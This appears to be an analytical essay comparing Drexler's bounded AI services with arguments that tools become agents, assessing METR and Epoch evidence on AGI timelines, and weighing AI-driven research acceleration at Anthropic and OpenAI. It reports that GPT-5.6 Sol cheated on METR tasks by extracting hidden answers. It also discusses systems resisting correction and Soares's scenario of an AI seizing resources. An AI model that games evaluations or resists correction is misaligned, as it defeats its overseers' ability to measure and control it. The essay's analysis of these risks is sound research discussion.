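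The tool's mistakes can still kill a patient, but only if people act on its scores, and they have a chance to notice the problem first. The agent may have sent the emails and spent the money before anyone reads its report. The agent could also do much good that the tool could not, such as noticing that two laboratories are about to run the same experiment.

Carlsmith worries most about the difference in the last row. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. A capable system that plans and understands what it could gain from power over people might actively resist correction. The molecule scorer can't do this, because it can't represent the hospital, its staff or its own off switch.

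Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, once gave a much more extreme version of this example, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, build robotic laboratories at the expense of the natural world, or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that nobody has to give the whole goal to one system. Scientists, funders, doctors, ethics committees and regulators already divide up cancer research, and different AI systems could help each of them. The law already requires oversight of experiments on patients, so oversight need not be an obstacle added for AI safety.

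### Bounded services

Drexler extends this answer to almost everything people might want from AI. In his proposal, called comprehensive AI services, many systems would each perform a bounded task with a clear end. A translation service might know a lot of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Other services would develop new ones when people asked for them. Together, the services could eventually do anything an AGI could, at a superhuman level, without any one system having its own goals for the future of the world.

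People would keep the important decisions. Drexler argues that an AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options and let a person choose. He makes an exception for tasks such as missile defence and financial trading, where a human would be too slow, but expects leaders to have enough time to think about strategy. Separate services could also criticise each other's proposals, which would make faulty or deceptive ones easier to spot.

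Drexler accepts that this would still be risky. Criminals could use the services, companies could make them addictive, and someone could use them to build the kind of agent he wants to avoid. He thinks people will probably build such agents unless others actively prevent it. He also warns that services working together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

In his discussion of specialisation, Carlsmith agrees that narrow planning systems look safer. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems about as useful for curing cancer as a general one, and much less dangerous. Specialised products also tend to be better at their one job. For example, an iPhone's torch and camera are worse than the best separate ones.

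Yet people carry iPhones because one device is more convenient than five. Carlsmith expects similar advantages for general AI. A flexible robot can keep working after the factory changes its product, and one assistant is easier to use than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. For some jobs, such as running a company, there may be too little data to train a specialist directly, so developers may have to start with a general system. Even a narrow planner could be very dangerous if it specialised in hacking into computers and copying itself.

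His most important point against relying on specialisation is that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can act as a general agent. The hospital could connect its molecule scorer to a program that orders chemicals, another that schedules experiments and a third that writes to patients. If each passed its results straight to the next, the combined system could make most of the mistakes in the right-hand column of the table, although no part of it would be general. If staff had to approve each step, the hospital would have something much closer to Drexler's proposal. The system's safety would then depend on those approvals at least as much as on how narrow the parts were.

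### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such approvals will not last. The essay mainly addresses an older proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who wanted advanced AI to work like Google Maps, which shows people the best route but doesn't drive them there. Branwen's reply applies equally to Drexler. He says people want to arrive without driving more than they want good advice about the route.

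Branwen also argues that speed gives competitors a reason to remove the human. Suppose a machine takes an hour to draft a contract and a lawyer takes an hour to check it. Even an infinitely fast machine could only halve the total time, because the lawyer would still need the hour. As the machine gets faster, the human accounts for more of the delay, and a competitor gains more by removing the human. In chess tournaments that let people use computers, human judgement at first improved the computer's play. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes were increasingly deciding games.

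Branwen's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, run experiments and look things up should learn more than one that passively receives data. An agent can also behave like a tool when acting would not help, so in principle it should never do worse, though Branwen acknowledges that this assumes it has learned when not to act. Language models also gained much of their breadth from tool-like training, by learning to predict text that people had already written. Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3, trained in this way, could imitate an agent.

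*Tools want to become agents*, a short post, adds that a tool that is asked for the best plan to achieve a goal should consider every available resource, including itself. The best plan may be for the owner to run the tool as an agent. The owner could refuse, but would then give up the plan the tool rated highest.

### What companies sold in 2025 and 2026

Sales since 2025 mostly support Branwen. According to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, programming tools moved beyond suggesting the next few lines to managing a wide range of development tasks, and software development became the use of agents with the most immediate business value. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp rise in the number and autonomy of agents during 2025, which continued into 2026.

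Customers paid a lot for agents. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026. The main causes were adoption by businesses and Claude Code, the company's programming agent. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) also notes that business users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much. Amplifying points out that this compares the heaviest users with an average, so it is weak evidence about typical customers. But it shows that some customers find agents valuable enough to pay far more for them.

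This counts against Drexler's 2019 claim that general agents would offer "no compelling value". *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, notes that he says little about when people would want agents. Drexler also pictured broad ability coming from many specialised systems, whereas the best-selling agents run on general-purpose models that can switch from programming to law or chemistry when a user asks.

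Drexler thinks that events have supported his view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later review of his ideas, he writes that the products called agents organise work on particular tasks and do not pursue goals of their own. This fairly describes much of what companies sold. A programmer typically asks a coding agent to fix a fault or add a feature, and the agent stops when it has finished. Sales of programming agents are also not evidence that boards or governments have handed over their strategic decisions. Most programming may still happen without agents. Amplifying (2026) found signs of an agent in 17.8% of a sample of 1,990 recent public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, although agents do not always leave a visible sign.

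So Branwen was right about what customers would buy, and Drexler was right that they would mostly use it for limited tasks. But the limits are getting looser. An agent on an assignment that lasts for weeks has many more chances to act between human checks, and Anthropic's own warning about reviewers suggests that people may not manage even those checks. Competition also discourages companies from slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Customers, though, put some pressure on companies in the other direction. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues found that doubts about agents' reliability and security had become a barrier to adopting them.

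## Do current trends point to AGI within a decade?

Anthropic expects its agents to take on assignments that last for weeks. AI systems have been completing longer and longer tasks for years, and a common argument that AGI is near extends this trend into the future. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI has become steadily more capable as developers have used more computing power and better training methods.
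2. Developers can keep increasing computing power and improving their methods for some years.
3. The gap between today's systems and AGI is small enough for this growth to close it within ten years.
4. So AGI will probably arrive by about 2036.

There is strong evidence that AI has improved steadily. Claims about how far today's systems are from AGI are much harder to support, because nobody has a scale that can measure that distance.

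### How METR measures progress

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

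p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also doesn't count a set of short, separate tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

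In early 2025, leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. Since 2024 it has doubled every three to four months, growing roughly tenfold a year.

By early 2026 the models had become too capable for the test to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could do nearly all the tasks, so few failures were left to show where its limit was. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

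*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was about 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because paying several experts to spend weeks on the same test is expensive. In January, too, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

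### Extending the line

If the horizon is now 40 hours, it must double about 5.6 times (log₂(2,000/40)) to reach 2,000 hours, or about a working year. That would take about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 40 months at the older rate of seven months per doubling. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, the horizon would reach a working year between spring 2028 and the end of 2029.

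The starting figure could easily be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

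| Horizon now | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 hours (40 is too high by a factor of 2.3) | 6.8 | 25 months | 48 months |
| 40 hours | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 92 hours (40 is too low by a factor of 2.3) | 4.4 | 16 months | 31 months |

An error in today's horizon therefore matters less than an error in the speed of growth. METR may have hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which could distort the measured speed, but ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data.

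Models that cheat make the horizon harder to measure. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) tested it and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

Doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks of two minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some early progress less impressive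 than it looks on the chart. It can't explain the fast growth since early 2025, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

A model with a 2,000-hour horizon could complete about half of the self-contained technical tasks that would take a skilled newcomer a year. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would not be AGI. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) points out that most projects lasting months require people to work together, whereas none of its tasks did. It is also unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works alone.

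The same note gives a reason to expect faster growth. AGI could do any task that people can, however long, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings should speed up at some point. Nobody knows when, and there is little data to estimate it from. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing only the assumption about this speed-up moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

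### The Epoch index and mathematics

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. The index can therefore compare models that took different tests, and it still works when models get full marks on one of them. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the record rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026. The margin of error on a single model's score is several points wide, so small differences between models mean little, but a rise of 15 points in a year is well outside that margin.

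GPT-6 Astra raised the record again, to 166. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks this score down into 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167.

The mathematics results of 2026 are the most striking evidence that AI is still improving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems written by mathematicians. Models have also solved open problems, which sceptics can't attribute to similar questions in the training data, since nobody had the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol had already settled the cycle double cover conjecture by July, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve other long-standing problems.

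These results show that language models can find things that experts had looked for and missed. They are weaker evidence about work in general, because mathematical answers are unusually easy to check. A computer can often do the checking, so developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts huge numbers of problems and a program rewards the successful attempts. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

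Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic problem with all these charts. A rise of one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but no measure of AI has units like that. Nobody knows whether the step from 150 to 160 on Epoch's index is as large as the step from 160 to 170, or whether a doubled time horizon means doubled ability. The charts could therefore show straight lines even if progress in the underlying ability were speeding up or slowing down.

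He is right that a straight line on such a chart can't establish how far away AGI is. But a forecast about one kind of task doesn't need a true scale of ability. If models could do a day's programming last winter and can do a week's now, it is reasonable to expect them to do a month's before long, whatever the correct units of intelligence are. It is harder to get from that forecast to one about everything people can do.

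### Data, chips and power

Developers can't continue these trends without more data, chips and electricity. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI found that developers could probably keep increasing the computing power for training leading models about fourfold each year until 2030. The largest training run would then use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by the supply of advanced chips. A run of that size would need several gigawatts, the output of several nuclear reactors.

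Data may run short sooner. In *Will we run out of data?* (updated in 2024), Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning is the best answer, because a model that practises on problems produces its own training material. But it works best when a program can check the results, so it is a good way round the shortage in programming but much less reliable in work such as management or teaching.

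Cost will probably slow the growth before 2036 even if nothing else does. Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had been rising 2.4-fold each year. If a training run costs $1 billion today, ten more years at that rate would bring the cost to about $6.3 trillion, roughly a fifth of what the American economy produces in a year. No company could afford that, and few governments would be willing to pay it.

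Part of the recent speed-up may also be temporary. Reinforcement learning once used only a small share of companies' computing budgets, so they could increase it very quickly. Once it uses a large share, they can increase it only about as fast as the whole budget grows.

The strongest reply is that AGI may not require ten more years of growth. Four more years at the recent pace would increase computing power enormously, and better training methods let developers get more from the same chips. This is a good reply, but it shortens the forecast. If more computing power is going to produce AGI, it will most likely do so by the early 2030s. If it hasn't by then, progress will probably slow, and the argument from current trends will weaken each year.

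### Are key innovations missing?

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible. If they are, he argues, researchers still need many key innovations, which more computing power and larger language models will not supply on their own. His claim is about superintelligence, so he could be right even if AGI arrived soon, but many people make the same objection to AGI.

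In June 2024 François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, called large language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He thought they were taking money and talent from better ideas, and that they relied on memorised patterns and could not adapt to new problems. Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored highly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, a test from Chollet's own organisation. Other ideas might have done better with the same money, but his remark is no longer good evidence that systems built on language models can't adapt to new problems. The score doesn't show whether they can do most jobs. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published no result for the model on GDPval, a test based on professional work.

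In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about methods rather than dates, so the result doesn't show that most experts consider AGI distant, although people still cite it as evidence of that. A researcher could have doubted the methods of the time and still expected someone to find better ones within ten years. Developers have also changed their methods since then, so the answers are now mainly of historical interest.

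Newport's critics can point out that the trend already includes innovations. Since 2019, when systems only predicted text, developers have taught models to follow instructions, reason step by step and use tools, and METR's trend line covers all of these changes. Anyone who extends the line is assuming that developers will keep finding useful ideas at about the same rate, which is more modest than assuming that size alone is enough.

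It could still be wrong, if AGI needs an idea of a different kind from these. The best candidate is probably the ability to keep learning after training, which even GPT-6 Astra lacks. A new employee who forgot everything each evening would not become good at most jobs. Developers can partly compensate by letting a model keep written notes, but it is unclear how much this will help. Newport doesn't list the innovations he has in mind, so we can't estimate from his essay how long they would take. He also dismisses the companies' hope that AI will make the discoveries itself, although METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was already speeding up research there.

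### Is AGI mathematically impossible?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that AGI is impossible, which would mean that none of these trends can lead to it. They say human intelligence is an ability of a complex system made up of the brain and body in their surroundings. The parts of such a system and the ways they affect each other keep changing, and what happens next depends on the context. Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics can't model a system like this accurately enough to reproduce its behaviour. Since computers can only run mathematical models, they conclude that no computer can have human-level intelligence.

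Conversation is one of their main examples. Each remark changes what the speakers know and want, and therefore what would make sense next. No collection of past conversations can represent all the situations that might come up, so a machine that learns from such a collection will fail in a new situation.

The strongest reply is that AGI only requires matching human performance, and a machine can do that without modelling how people achieve it. Aircraft engineers never needed an accurate model of a bird, and Stockfish beats every human chess player without simulating a brain.

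Landgrebe and Smith can answer that the problem remains, because conversation, business and politics are complex systems too, and a machine that deals with them would need an adequate model of them. But people don't have an accurate model of these systems either. They misunderstand each other, make bad investments and fail to foresee wars. A machine would only have to do as well as people do, and a rough model may be enough for that. The weather is also too complex to predict exactly, yet computers make useful forecasts several days ahead.

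Their argument therefore doesn't prove that AGI is impossible, but it gives a good reason to expect AI to have most trouble where the situation keeps changing and past examples are a poor guide. Tests on real work give some support to this prediction.

### Benchmark tasks and untidy work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Most jobs are less tidy. An employee has to work out what a customer wants, remember what a colleague said last month and decide when the work is good enough. METR found that AI did worse on its messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, which code can pass even when it is too badly written to use.

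The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though two had the highest scores on its index.

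Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. According to Faisal's summary, the horizon on real work at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

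These ratios are rough. Naam derived the horizons from scores on Epoch's index, not from METR's measurements. He also responds to critics who suggest that Anthropic, which has published much less, may be far ahead, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are. Still, the errors would have to be very large to remove the gap, and the gap is consistent with what METR and Epoch found on their own messy tasks.

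The best defence of the forecast is that the gap is real but only amounts to a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real work grows as fast as the horizon on tests, it will lag by 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or by about three years at seven months per doubling. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, although the horizons themselves differ widely. Models also show signs of progress on judgement. According to Faisal, every model a year ago was "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, whereas METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

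Naam disputes that the growth is equally fast. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict, so the gap was widening. If that continues, real work will lag further and further behind the tests. But four months is a short period, and employees may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

Very capable AI within ten years is possible even from Naam's low starting point. Going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours takes about 13 doublings, which would take just under four years at 3.6 months each, or seven and a half years at seven months each. It would take more than ten years only if each doubling took more than about nine months. Nobody yet has enough data on real work to say whether it does, and a 2,000-hour horizon on research at an AI company would still leave out most of what people do.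 AGI by 2036 is therefore a realistic possibility that governments and companies should plan for. A forecast of AGI by 2028 has much less support, because it assumes that progress on tidy technical tasks will carry over almost immediately to everything else.

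## Will AI that does AI research bring superintelligence sooner?

Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind AI's progress. If AI takes over that work, progress could become much faster than past trends suggest. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good thought the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Many researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement.

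The argument leaves out how large each improvement would be, and an intelligence explosion requires improvements that don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would be better than the last, but none would be more than about 21% better than the first.

### When the feedback speeds up

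The modern form of the argument requires only AI that can do AI research, not a machine that surpasses people at everything. It also quantifies the improvements with r, the number of times software capability doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software capability here means how much useful work AI software gets out of a fixed supply of chips. If AI does all the research, doubling software capability also doubles the amount of research done each month.

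To double capability again, the AI needs 2^(1/r) times as much total research as before, but it now works twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last. The doublings get quicker if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
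|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | About 510 years |

Small differences in r greatly change the outcome, and nobody knows r well. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers outcomes from a rapid explosion to progress that fizzles out. The value of r is also unlikely to stay constant for ten doublings, because there must be some limit to how much work a chip can do.

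### Waiting for computers

The calculation also assumes that research needs only researchers. AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which need chips, and a faster researcher doesn't make the chips run faster. Suppose a research project is 60% thinking and programming and 40% waiting for computers. If AI makes the first part seven times faster, the project takes 0.6/7 + 0.4, or about 0.49, of the original time, so it goes only about 2.1 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking and programming would make it only 2.5 times faster.

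Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the same reasoning to programming. If half the work is something other than writing code, and nothing can replace it, faster coding can at most double output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling assumptions.

The ceiling holds only if the 40% can't shrink, but researchers with more time to think might run smaller experiments or drop bad ideas before testing them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a model in which labour and computing matter equally and can partly replace each other. Progress in this model rises with the square root of the speed of labour, with no ceiling, so making researchers seven times faster speeds up the discovery of better methods by √7, or about 2.6 times.

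But in her model, even a modest speed-up in overall progress requires researchers to work much faster. Better methods are only one source of progress, because companies also train models on more chips. For AI to double the overall pace, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast, and researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that Anthropic's staff would now need to work about ten times as fast.

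### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad emphasizes this difficulty in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), which argues against the claim that self-improving AI would get better at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and he doesn't think its defenders have supplied it.

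He argues that good ideas become harder to find in almost every field. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s the industry needed roughly 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace. He adds that one slow stage can hold up a whole process, and that chips and energy run into physical limits. He also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to the things developers can easily increase. In chess and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance.

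The main reply is that diminishing returns don't by themselves prevent an explosion, because r already accounts for them and an explosion depends on whether r is above 1. Thorstad's own example weakens his argument. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same four decades, or about five times for each doubling of researchers. Human researchers could not exploit such a high return because better chips don't produce more chip designers, whereas AI research could because better AI software does produce more AI researchers.

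The comparison makes the reply look somewhat stronger than it is, because the chip industry also spent vast sums on factories, and AI software may be harder to improve. Thorstad can also still appeal to his point about chess. Ten doublings of software capability would let a company run 1,000 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, but might make each of them only moderately cleverer. That would still transform research, but it would not be the explosion he has in mind. His arguments are a good reason not to treat an explosion as inevitable, but they do not show that r is below 1, which would take measurements.

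### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, has come closest to making such measurements inside a leading company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

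METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

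The result is less certain than that interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. The result also depends a good deal on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace.

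METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI was not yet contributing very significantly by itself to the most important parts of training. So if METR is right, most of the speed-up came from people working with AI, and the loop Good described still depended on them.

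Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material included estimates of how fast training methods were improving, details of bottlenecks, and, according to Cotra, the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that finding on trust.

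METR deserves a fair amount of trust because it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence METR's findings depended on, and it did so prominently. But METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

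In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), however, a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

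Anthropic then quickly changed its position. In early November, it wrote in its share-offering document that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended version on 10 November it said that it had. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and people who cite it as proof that AI has already doubled the pace of research are claiming more than Anthropic did.

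### Tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
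| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates roughly doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones in seven months, but they varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If every project needs some of both, the second kind becomes the bottleneck.

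Researchers at OpenAI evidently find the agents useful, since some were using up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on them, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). In an earlier report with the same title, from September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures. People still choose what to study and which results to pursue.

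A small experiment measured speed more directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent up to eight hours making a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is better evidence than asking people how much faster they feel. But the task was well defined, with a result that could be timed. The experiment also compared two AI models, so it didn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

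### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but two weeks later he was much less comfortable with them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that people have concluded far too much from the report.

He thinks METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training as a cause, but not faster growth in the computing used for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more chips to test their ideas, so Anthropic probably did. According to a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental computing would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI were no more helpful than before.

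If progress has doubled, that would still leave a factor of about 1.6 (2 ÷ 1.24) to explain. And if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its staff more productive, AI is still an indirect cause. The distinction matters for forecasting, though, because a company can copy AI researchers at will but can't keep doubling the growth of its experiments without buying enormous numbers of chips.

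Tadepalli also finds the reported speedup of staff implausible. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees used emoji to report how much faster the latest model made them, and by October the reported speedup had reached 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra had noticed that it fitted her guess of ten, and Tadepalli had earlier used a figure of seven to account for the acceleration. He now points out that a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing, than give up the best AI models.

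His figures imply that making every researcher seven times faster is worth about as much as having 49 times as many researchers, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. The 98% follows from this, since a company left with one forty-ninth of its staff has lost about 98% of them.

OpenAI asked its researchers a version of this question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing, or 40% of its staff, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, that makes people only about 1.3 times faster. This understates AI's total effect, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. However, GPT-5.2 dates from late 2025, about when METR's period of acceleration began, so it is a fair baseline for the change METR measured. But people are not very good at answering such questions. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff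 survey for its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. That criticism also applies to OpenAI's survey, and even more to emoji on Slack.

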